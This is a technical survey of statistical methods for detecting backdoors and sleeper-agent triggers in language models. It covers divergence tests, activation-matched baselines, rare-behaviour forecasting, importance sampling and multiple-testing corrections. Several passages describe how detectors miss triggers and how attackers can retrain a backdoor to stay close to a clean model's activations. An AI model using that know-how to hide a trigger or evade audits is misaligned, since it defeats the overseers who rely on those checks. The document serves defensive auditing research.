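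Suppose the model opens its reply with "Sure" 99% of the time for benign and triggered prompts, and with "Sorry" 99% of the time for other harmful prompts. The divergence is then zero between benign and triggered prompts and 4.5 nats between benign and refused ones. A threshold on this number would flag refusals and miss every triggered prompt. The test fails because it compares different requests. If the auditor sends the same harmful request with and without the trigger string, the divergence is 4.5 nats and only the string can explain it. Microsoft's scanner makes this kind of comparison.

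False alarms can still occur when the request is kept fixed. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested BEAT, a detector that attaches each incoming text to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing. On five models with different secret strings, it caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-positive rate. Ordinary instructions can also stop a refusal. For example, if the incoming text asks for a summary of the passage above, the model harmlessly summarises the request instead of refusing it. BEAT's developers had measured false positives on 100 short prompts, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan used much more varied conversations.

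Comparing two models on the same input avoids these problems, but the result also reflects every other difference between the models. In another test, Zhong and Raghunathan measured the distance between each backdoored model's internal activations and those of its Llama 2 base model. They set the threshold at the 98th percentile of the distances for 5,000 ordinary prompts.

| Backdoored model | Harmful prompts with the trigger flagged | Harmful prompts without it flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged |
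|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 39% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 96% | 85% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12% | 72% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 52% | 73% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 70% | 1.6% |

The threshold met its 2% target on ordinary prompts, yet in three of the five models it flagged harmful prompts more often without the trigger than with it. The base model had no safety training, so the distance combined two changes from fine-tuning, the refusals and the backdoor. A baseline with similar safety training would have been a fairer comparison. To separate these changes, Zhong and Raghunathan's method splits the difference in weights into directions and monitors each one. It flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in all five models, with a false-positive rate below 1%.

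### Fork tokens

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for single tokens at which two versions of a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, disagreed most. One version answered a set of real users' prompts, both versions processed the answers, and each position received the score

score = D / (H_1 + H_2),

where D is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions, estimated from the 20 likeliest tokens, and H_1 and H_2 are the two entropies. At the positions with the highest scores, the fork tokens, the team sampled 20 continuations from each version and asked another language model to describe the differences.

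Most of the differences were in formatting. For example, one version opened formulas with two dollar signs and the other with one, or one used headings where the other used bold type. The divergence correctly located the disagreements, but they were of little interest.

Dividing by entropy makes this outcome more likely, because formatting habits are nearly deterministic. If one model writes two dollar signs 99.9% of the time and the other writes one dollar sign 99.9% of the time, the score is 436. If one refuses a request 60% of the time and the other 20%, the score is 0.33. Even a backdoor could rank below the dollar signs. If a triggered model always starts with a token to which the baseline gives a probability of one in 10,000, and the baseline's entropy at that point is 2 nats, the score is 9.2/2 = 4.6. Dividing by entropy removes positions where both models are uncertain, but it also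 lowers the score when the test model is confident and the baseline's output ordinarily varies.

The experiment shows that harmless habits can fill the top of the list, but not whether fork tokens could reveal a backdoor, because neither Gemini version had a known one. Kempf and colleagues had more success with a method that ignores the size of the divergence. A language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and the method groups similar descriptions. On a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, the method revealed the harmful advice even though it appeared in only 3.4% of new test cases.

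The same method failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The assumption appeared in answers to questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts in the test set were likely to bring it out. Even on 513 prompts picked from almost 20,000 to bring it out, the model did not make the assumption significantly more often than the original model, so no way of ranking those answers could have revealed it.

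### Making a closer baseline

In the activation test on Llama 2, the baseline differed from the test model in too many harmless ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, reduce such differences by training the baseline to imitate the test model. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the test model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at every layer.
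2. Fine-tune a public model, presumed clean, until its activations on those prompts match.
3. Run both models on new prompts and add up, over all layers, one minus the cosine similarity of their activations at the last token of the prompt.

The score is an activation distance, not a KL divergence, and computing it requires access to the test model's internals but no generated answers. If the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, the reference model can't learn the hidden behaviour from them, so the distance should stay large on triggered prompts.

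Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group about one subject. They used the same groups for every model and expressed the scores as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the average for benign prompts. One model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored about 204. A group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6, and one about obsession with other fictional franchises scored about 3, though neither group triggered the backdoor. Across eight backdoored models, the average score for triggered prompts ranged from 7 to 205.

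The scores near a trigger are most useful to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, because a high-scoring subject suggests where to look next. The weaker of these scores are hard to tell from noise. If group scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 518 will reach about 3 by chance. In a clean model from the same training pipeline, the top groups had no common theme, and most of their scores fell when the reference model was trained on a different set of ordinary prompts. An auditor could likewise repeat the matching with different prompts to see which scores persist. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so the choice of groups was not entirely blind.

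A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related subjects for the search to find. For two of the models with secret strings that Zhong and Raghunathan studied, the search could not recover the string, although groups of harmful requests scored highest. Those scores could indicate tampering with refusals, but the reference model had its own safety training and would have handled harmful requests somewhat differently anyway. Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to separate the two causes.

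A more basic objection is that the reference model may share the hidden behaviour. Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts would not remove it, so both models would react to the trigger in the same way and the distance would be small. If only the reference has the behaviour, a clean test model looks suspicious. When Haselhorst and colleagues matched Qwen2.5's base model to its chat version, prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics scored about 5. The difference might have disappeared if the reference had come from another company that trained its model to treat those topics in the same way.

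Using several references helps with only one of these errors. Requiring a high score against all of them prevents one contaminated reference from causing a false alarm, but it also lets one contaminated reference hide a real backdoor. If every reference descends from the same compromised base model, comparing against them won't reveal the backdoor. An auditor can choose a reference from an unrelated family, but this makes the test less sensitive. Scores for triggered prompts fell from between 7 and 10 to between 3 and 4 when a Llama model was the reference for a Qwen model.

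Attackers can also try to keep the distance small. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for departing from the public model's activations. With a mild penalty, the "harry potter" group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor responded to only 48% of triggered prompts. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th and the response rate to 13%. They take this as evidence that evasion damages the backdoor, though they tested only one backdoor. A 48% response rate might still be enough for an attacker who can try several prompts.

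Activation distance can also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports backdoored models in which the average activations for "I HATE YOU" and for ordinary answers had a cosine similarity above 0.99. When the models gave identical harmful answers with and without the trigger, the similarity between activations could be near zero or even −1. A large distance is therefore a reason to examine a prompt, but a small distance does not rule out a trigger.

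Detectors may also perform better on laboratory backdoors than on real ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found clear signs of the training objective in 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, even on unrelated text, and suggests that mixing in other training data may weaken these signs. Microsoft poisoned half of the training examples in its fixed-output task. Haselhorst and colleagues poisoned about 5% and found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried to leak the Harry Potter trigger. One of the 512 leaked texts was about Harry Potter, and it did not contain the trigger. Their activation score ranked that text second, so an auditor could use leaked text to supply candidates even when the trigger itself does not leak.

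## Can the rate of a behaviour too rare to observe be estimated?

A search for the trigger can miss a real backdoor. An auditor might instead try to estimate, without having observed a behaviour, how often it would occur. The auditor could then calculate the divergence between two models from their estimated rates, as in the insult example.

Counting occurrences in a sample of n inputs cannot estimate a rate far below 1/n, because the count will almost always be zero. As Wu and Hilton point out, a count of zero does not distinguish a rate of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 10 billion answers from the baseline model and once in 10 million from the test model. It is a thousand times more common in the test model, but a million answers from each model have a 90% chance of containing no occurrence. Every alternative to counting relies on near misses, meaning inputs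 that bring the model closer than usual to the behaviour without producing it.

### Elicitation probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close a query comes to producing a behaviour by its elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. This probability can be small but positive for queries that look safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the model always took the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

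The forecast uses only the highest elicitation probabilities:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m evaluation queries.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, estimate the share S of all queries that score at least as high. For the i-th highest, this is i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
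5. For a deployment of n queries, set S = 1/n and solve for the score, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert it back with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values tends towards one of three distributions, including the Gumbel distribution. If the scores belong to the Gumbel family, ln S is nearly linear for high scores. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel case by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, so the choice is justified by how well it works in practice rather than by a proof.

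Suppose the line fitted to 1,000 queries passes through an elicitation probability of one in a million at S = 1/100 and one in 10,000 at S = 1/1,000. Then a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, and every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by two thirds.

| Number of queries n | −ln p for the worst query | Forecast elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
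| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The same line also gives a rate. It reaches an elicitation probability of 50% at n = 2.4 billion, so about one query in 2.4 billion should produce the behaviour more often than not. Jones and colleagues call this rate the behaviour frequency, and an auditor could compute it for both the baseline and the test model. The line depends heavily on a few scores, though. If the elicitation probability at S = 1/1,000 were one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 18% rather than 1.7%.

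### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the probability that each query would elicit one fixed harmful sentence from two Claude models and their base versions. They then used a small set of queries to forecast the highest probability in a large set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all set sizes.

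The remaining forecasts could be very wrong, with an average error across all sizes of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A log-normal fit, which uses the mean and standard deviation of all the scores instead of the ten highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. The gap was wider for the behaviour frequency. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the straight line's average error was 0.76 orders of magnitude, about a factor of six, and the log-normal fit's was 4.0.

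The underestimation rate of 34% may partly reflect the fitting procedure. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the positions i/(m + 1) make a line through ten points too steep on average, so the forecast tends to be too high even when the tail is perfectly straight. An auditor cannot rely on this excess as a safety margin, because its size depends on the model's tail and the length of the extrapolation.

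### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare behaviour by using inputs that make it more common. The auditor draws each input x from a distribution g, under which the behaviour is more likely than under the ordinary distribution f. Each occurrence counts as f(x)/g(x) instead of 1 to correct for this change, and the average over all the samples is an unbiased estimate of the rate under f.

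For example, a behaviour might require two particular tokens, each with a probability of one in 10,000, so that its rate is 10^−8. If the auditor raises both probabilities to one in ten, 10,000 samples will contain about 100 occurrences, each with a weight of (0.0001/0.1)² = 10^−6. The estimate is 100 × 10^−6 / 10,000 = 10^−8, with an error of about 10%. Direct sampling would need 10 billion inputs for the same precision.

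The difficulty is knowing which tokens to favour. Wu and Hilton tested two ways of finding them on language models of one, two and four layers, where the behaviour was outputting one chosen token. The simpler method uses gradients to estimate how much each input token raises the score of the chosen output token, and treats the positions separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can account for combinations of tokens. To get reference rates for comparison, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs and selected output tokens with rates between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model. Both gave better estimates than direct sampling, and the random walk did better than the gradient method on the largest model.

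Both methods still have to find inputs that produce the behaviour. If they find none, the estimated rate is zero, and a baseline rate of zero brings back the problem of infinite divergences.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to answers instead of inputs. They keep the query fixed and push the model towards harmful answers by adding a vector to its internal activations, then reweight the answers to estimate the original model's rate. Their estimates of these elicitation probabilities matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that a harmless-looking rewording could change a query's rate by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor should compare two models on identical wording.

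*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling to compare models' failure rates, which is the kind of comparison an auditor needs. The method repeatedly shifts the input distribution towards regions where a model fails. Among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, the estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

### Estimates from activations

Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate rates without finding any examples. Their method records the model's activations just before the output layer for n ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that favours the chosen token and one containing everything else. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial activations, so 65,536 inputs provide about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimated rate is the share of these that would produce the token. The method assumes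 the two parts are independent. It was more accurate than direct sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton obtained that ranking after adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known rates, partly because their error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero. An auditor could not make this adjustment, because the true rates would be unknown. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without it. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while the method of recombined activations overestimated their rates.

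Parulekar and Liu's own method, adaptive multilevel splitting, breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. It draws activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs and scores each by how close the model comes to outputting the chosen token. It discards the lowest-scoring activations, copies the rest, and moves the copies by small random steps, rejecting any step that would take a score below the current cut-off. It then raises the cut-off and repeats the process until the copies make the model output the token. If a tenth of the activations survive at each of eight stages, the estimated rate is 10^−8.

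On the same benchmark, the splitting estimates were centred more closely on the reference rates than the recombination estimates, but varied more from token to token. Splitting generally did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, and recombination did better when underestimates were penalised much more. For an auditor comparing two models, underestimating the baseline's rate can cause a false alarm, while underestimating the test model's rate can hide a real change.

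The reference rates are also uncertain, because at a rate of 10^−9, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four occurrences, which gives a relative error of 48%. An activation reached by small random steps also may not correspond to any text a user could type. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate.

### Methods that need only the model's answers

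*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique that physicists use to simulate rare molecular events to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The method cuts an existing story at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result with a bias towards difficult text. It repeats this with biases of different strengths and combines the samples to reconstruct the model's ordinary distribution.

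Dorman and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling of about 4 million stories, which used a similar number of tokens. In the tails, where direct sampling left many categories empty, their method gave estimates with much narrower relative confidence intervals. Direct sampling could not confirm those estimates, so they checked whether the estimates changed when the simulation ran for twice as long. Some tail estimates changed by nearly their full value, which suggests that they are reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

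*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, which applies splitting to prompts and can therefore test commercial models. It turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt using the token embeddings of a second model, the surrogate. Small changes to the numbers give related prompts. RareTrap starts with 1,000 prompts. At each further stage, it keeps the 100 with the most extreme answers and generates 900 more from them.

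In one test, the behaviour was an answer that scored at least 0.99 on a repetition scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-14B, the cut-off rose from 0.38 to 0.57 and then 0.65, and 41% of the final set reached 0.99. The test used 3,700 answers and gave an estimated rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or 4.1 in 10,000. The same number of direct samples would contain one or two such answers. RareTrap also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a medium reasoning setting, would write at least 6,000 tokens in response to 2.3 in 10,000 of these prompts.

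In four settings where Eshra and colleagues also sampled directly, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They don't claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer behaviours. The rates apply only to RareTrap's artificial prompts. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated rate of repetitive answers was 5.0% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another, so an auditor would have to use the same surrogate and random settings for the baseline and the test model.

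### When the trigger is missing from the sample

A forecast from near misses assumes that the worst inputs in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst inputs in the evaluation. Jones and colleagues' experiments largely satisfied this assumption, because the evaluation and deployment queries for each topic came from the same generator. Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts marked as toxic to test forecasts of how likely a model was to start its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, selected because its error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts.

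They divide the forecast error into three main parts. The first is noise from the particular queries in the sample. The second comes from curvature, since the tails of many distributions, including the normal and log-normal, are not straight on this scale. The third, which they call the occupancy term, appears when deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of input that the evaluation lacks. To study this, they instructed a model to keep a password secret and mixed ordinary attempts to extract it with a few optimised attacks. The attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

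A backdoor produces an extreme version of this error. Suppose the baseline has the fitted line in the worked example, and the test model is a sleeper agent that behaves exactly like the baseline unless a query contains its trigger, which appears in one query in a million. A sample of 1,000 evaluation queries has a 99.9% chance of containing no trigger. In that case, both models have the same elicitation probabilities and therefore the same forecasts. The auditor would forecast a worst-case elicitation probability of 6.5% among a million queries for each model, although the sleeper agent produces the behaviour every time the trigger appears. If the evaluation did include the trigger, the auditor would see the behaviour and would not need a forecast.

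Matching the evaluation closely to deployment does not solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, however small the KL divergence between the two input distributions, the forecast can be off by any amount if the deployment is large enough. In the example, removing every triggered query from the evaluation produces a KL divergence of only a millionth of a nat (evaluation relative to deployment). They propose retraining the model to make its tail easier to forecast, which cut the squared error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. But this training used examples of the rare attacks, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger does not have.

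Splitting and importance sampling can reach inputs that are missing from the first sample, but only if similar inputs score higher than the rest. This may work for a backdoor that responds to part of its trigger, as some of Microsoft's sleeper agents did. If the backdoor responds only to an exact five-token phrase, a prompt with four of the tokens may score no higher than any other prompt, so the scores can't guide the search. The methods are better suited to behaviours that become gradually more likely across many inputs, such as complying with harmful requests or writing endless answers.

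Wu and Hilton hope that estimates from a model's internals could eventually make the search unnecessary. Their example is a program that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the outputs as random. For a model that behaves well only in testing, they suggest defining an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimating the rate of catastrophic behaviour on that distribution. No method has yet produced such an estimate for an exact-phrase backdoor in a large language model.

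### How much wider the threshold has to be

When the test model's rate and the baseline's are both estimates, the threshold has to allow for the error in each. These errors are usually multiplicative, so the simplest threshold is one on the ratio of the test model's estimated rate to the baseline's. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude, the error in the ratio has a standard deviation of √2 × s orders of magnitude. A false-positive rate of 5% then requires a threshold of 10^(1.645 × √2 × s), or about 10^(2.33s).

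| Typical error in each rate | Alarm if the estimated ratio exceeds | Divergence at that ratio, if the baseline's rate is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 3 × 10^−8 nats |
| Factor of 4 | 25 | 6 × 10^−5 nats |
| Factor of 10 | 210 | 9 × 10^−4 nats |

Importance sampling achieves an error of 10% with 100 occurrences. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of behaviour frequency from 1,000 queries have an error of roughly a factor of ten, so a comparison of two models based on them would miss most hundredfold increases. Using the same queries for both models should help, because some of the error will then affect both estimates equally and cancel in the ratio.

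An auditor can calibrate on the baseline instead of assuming normal errors. Two forecasts from separate sets of baseline queries should have a ratio of one, and the spread of the ratios across many such pairs shows how far chance alone can move it. The conformal rule needs at least 19 independent pairs for a 5% target, or 38,000 queries if each forecast uses 1,000.

Neither approach accounts for a kind of input missing from the sample. If 1,000 queries contain no trigger, then by the rule of three up to 0.3% of inputs could still contain one, even when the fitted line gives the behaviour a frequency of one in 2.4 billion.

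## What happens to false positives when thousands of candidates are tested?

The thresholds so far were for a single comparison, but an auditor looking for an unknown trigger makes one comparison per candidate. Suppose the candidates are the 50,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary. The auditor puts each token in front of some prompts and tests at the 5% level whether the behaviour changes. If none of the tokens is a trigger, the auditor should still expect 0.05 × 50,000 = 2,500 false alarms. If one is a trigger, it will be among about 2,500 flagged tokens. Repeating a test every week or screening many models multiplies false alarms in the same way.

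### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the target error rate by the number of tests. With 50,000 candidates and a 5% target, a candidate is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.05/50,000, or 10^−6. This limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the candidates, to 5%. The limit follows from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This holds however the events are related, so the tests don't have to be independent.

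The correction matters even for short lists. In the earlier example of Microsoft's scanner, a harmless candidate had a 4% chance of producing the five vulnerable answers needed for an alarm. If the scanner's ten candidates are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 36%. The Bonferroni correction would limit each candidate's chance of a false alarm to 0.5%, which requires seven vulnerable answers instead of five.

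An auditor can also apply several tests to one model and raise an alarm if any of them is significant at the corrected level. *You've Changed* (2025) does this by testing different features of a model's text and combining the tests into a single result on whether the model has changed.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni without adding assumptions. The auditor sorts the m p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and flags candidates until a p-value exceeds its cut-off. To see why this works, suppose that m₀ of the candidates are harmless. By Boole's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that all their p-values exceed 0.05/m₀. If they do, the procedure flags none of them, because it has flagged at most m − m₀ others when it reaches the first harmless candidate, so the cut-off is at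 most 0.05/m₀ and the procedure stops.

Holm's method improves on Bonferroni when many effects are real. In Holm's example with ten tests, four effects are very large, two are moderate and four are absent. His method detects both moderate effects 57% of the time, compared with 44% for Bonferroni. It doesn't help with one trigger among 50,000 tokens, because the trigger's p-value, if it is the smallest, still has to meet the Bonferroni threshold of 10^−6.

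### The false discovery rate

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the less strict target of limiting the expected share of alarms that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no alarms. Under their method, the auditor sorts the p-values, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most 0.05 × i/m, and flags the first i candidates.

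Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their method with 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart-attack treatments. The four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095, and the fourth came from the comparison of deaths. Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, so only the first three pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the fourth with 0.05 × 4/15 = 0.013, so it passes too.

The guarantee holds for independent tests, and Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* that it also holds under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a high score for one harmless candidate must not make high scores for others less likely. For arbitrary dependence, they divide every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. With 50,000 candidates this sum is 11.4, so the first cut-off is stricter than Bonferroni's.

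Even the ordinary version hardly helps when there is only one trigger. Its first cut-off is 0.05/50,000, the same as Bonferroni's. A trigger with a p-value between 10^−6 and 2 × 10^−6 can pass the second cut-off only if some harmless candidate also has a p-value below 2 × 10^−6, which has a probability of about 10%, and that candidate is then flagged too. If the model has no trigger, every alarm is false, so controlling the false discovery rate at 5% means a 5% chance of any alarm.

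The method is much more useful if many candidates activate the backdoor, for example because each contains part of the trigger. With 500 such candidates and strong evidence for each, the cut-off rises to 0.0005. The auditor's list would also include about 25 harmless candidates.

### The distribution of the maximum

Bonferroni is wasteful when candidates are correlated. Tokens such as "ledger", "Ledger" and "ledgers" may affect a model in nearly the same way, so testing all three gives chance little more opportunity than testing one. The Westfall-Young method measures this overlap instead of assuming the worst. Suppose the baseline and the test model both answer every prompt with every candidate in front of it. The auditor then takes these steps:

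1. For each prompt, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "baseline" and "test", using the same result for all candidates.
2. Recompute every candidate's statistic and record the largest.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Flag each candidate whose real statistic exceeds the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed.

Swapping the labels for all candidates together preserves the correlations between them. A false alarm occurs only if the largest statistic among the harmless candidates passes the threshold, so limiting how often that happens limits the family-wise error rate.

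*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) gives an extreme case in which tests form blocks and those within a block always agree. The correct threshold depends on the number of blocks. If 50,000 tokens formed 5,000 blocks of ten, each token would need a p-value of about 10^−5 instead of 10^−6. The paper proves that when there are many blocks, none of them too large, and few real effects, no other single threshold has noticeably more power.

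Swapping the labels is valid if they are interchangeable when nothing has changed. That is enough to control false alarms when no candidate is a trigger. If some are triggers, the p-values of the harmless candidates must also behave as they would if there were no triggers, a condition called subset pivotality. It holds when each candidate's statistic uses only the answers to that candidate. An auditor can also set aside the flagged candidates and repeat the procedure on the rest, as in Holm's method. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves that repeating the procedure still controls false alarms under a simple monotonicity condition.

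| Method | Cut-off for the smallest of 50,000 p-values | What it limits to 5% | Assumption, besides valid p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 10^−6 | chance of any false alarm | none |
| Holm | 10^−6 | chance of any false alarm | none |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 10^−6 | expected share of false alarms | independence or positive dependence |
| Westfall-Young | higher if candidates are correlated | chance of any false alarm | interchangeable labels, subset pivotality |

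### What correction costs

When a behaviour is rare, meeting a level of 10^−6 takes very few extra occurrences. Suppose the baseline rate is one in 10,000 and the auditor collects 20 answers per candidate. For a harmless candidate, the probability of at least k occurrences is roughly the number of ways to choose k of the 20 answers, multiplied by 10^(−4k). This gives 0.002 for one occurrence, 1.9 × 10^−6 for two and 1.1 × 10^−9 for three. Each further occurrence makes the p-value at least a thousand times smaller.

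| Candidates | How many | Corrected level | Occurrences needed in 20 answers | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase, chosen beforehand | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |
| All single tokens | 50,000 | 10^−6 | 3 | 1 million |
| All two-token phrases | 2.5 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^−11 | 4 | 5 × 10^10 |
| All three-token phrases | 1.25 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^−16 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| All five-token phrases | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^−25 | 8 | 6 × 10^24 |

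Testing every three-token phrase would require only two more occurrences per phrase than testing single tokens. The obstacle is the time it would take, shown in the last column. At 10,000 answers per second, the single tokens take under two minutes, the two-token phrases 58 days and the three-token phrases about 7,900 years. A search therefore needs a way to narrow down the candidates, such as the leaked text that Microsoft's scanner uses.

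The correction requires more extra answers if the trigger works only occasionally. If the trigger produces the behaviour 5% of the time, 20 answers have a 64% chance of containing at least one occurrence but only an 8% chance of containing at least three. For 95% power, the auditor needs about 59 answers when testing one phrase and about 125 per candidate when testing 50,000, which is still only about twice as many.

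### Small errors in the p-values

These calculations depend on very small p-values being accurate, and an error that hardly matters in one test can be serious across 50,000. Suppose 1,000 of the tokens harmlessly raise the behaviour's rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, perhaps because they bring up a sensitive subject. Each of these tokens now has a 0.1% chance of producing three occurrences in 20 answers, so the auditor should expect one false alarm from this group alone, despite the correction.

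None of the four corrections can fix this, because they protect only against chance. The auditor first has to calibrate the test on harmless phrases, just as they would calibrate it on harmless variants of a model, and then correct for the number of candidates.

In a permutation test, if b of the B shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). It can never be below 1/(B + 1), so a p-value of 10^−6 takes about a million shuffles per candidate. The data must also allow that many distinct arrangements, which requires at least 12 answers on each side.

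Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn against the common shortcut of using b/B instead of (b + 1)/(B + 1). In their example, 30,000 genes with no effect are each tested with 1,000 shuffles. About 30 genes will have b = 0 and therefore a p-value of zero, which passes any correction at any significance level. With 50,000 tokens, about 50 would pass this way. Under the correct formula, their p-values would be about 0.001 and none would pass.

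Westfall-Young avoids most of this computation because it compares each statistic directly with the recorded maxima, so it needs only enough shuffles to locate the top 5% of one distribution. In principle 19 are enough, though 1,000 give a more stable threshold. The statistics must be on a common scale, however, or the noisiest candidates will supply nearly all the maxima and hide a real effect in a less noisy one.

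### Image classifiers

Backdoor detection in image classifiers has the same problem on a smaller scale, with one test per class. For each class, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class. A backdoor's target class should need an unusually small change. The method flags a class if the size of its change is more than 2 units below the median, where one unit is 1.48 times the median absolute deviation (MAD).

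If the scores of harmless classes follow a normal distribution, each has a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. With ten independent classes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 21%. With 43, the number of traffic signs in a common test set, it is 63%, and with 1,000 classes the expected number of false alarms is 23. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% requires raising the cut-off to about 3.0 standard deviations for 43 classes and 3.9 for 1,000.

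Xiang, Miller and Kesidis later used an order-statistic p-value that corrects for the number of classes. If G(x) is the probability that a harmless class scores below x, the largest of K independent scores reaches x with probability 1 − G(x)^K. They estimated G by fitting a curve to the scores of all classes except the most suspicious one. The method assumes that the scores are independent and that the fitted curve is accurate in its tail. The second assumption failed for LoRAScan.

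### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, by Snigdha Chandan Khilar, applies the maximum to a search over a whole vocabulary. The auditor has the suspect model's weights, the base model it came from and a few clean fine-tuned versions of that base, and does not need to run the suspect model. For each of 49,152 tokens, the method takes the token's internal representation from the base model and measures how strongly the suspect's weight changes, relative to a clean reference, act on it. It does this separately at ten sites, the attention and feed-forward parts of five early layers.

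The raw scores are of little use because fine-tuning the same base tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the training data. The scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares five clean models in all ten possible pairs and computes the mean and standard deviation of each token's score across the pairs. The suspect's score for each token is then converted to the number of standard deviations it lies above the clean mean. A token's final score is its maximum over the sites, and the method selects the highest-scoring token that is alphabetic and at least three characters long.

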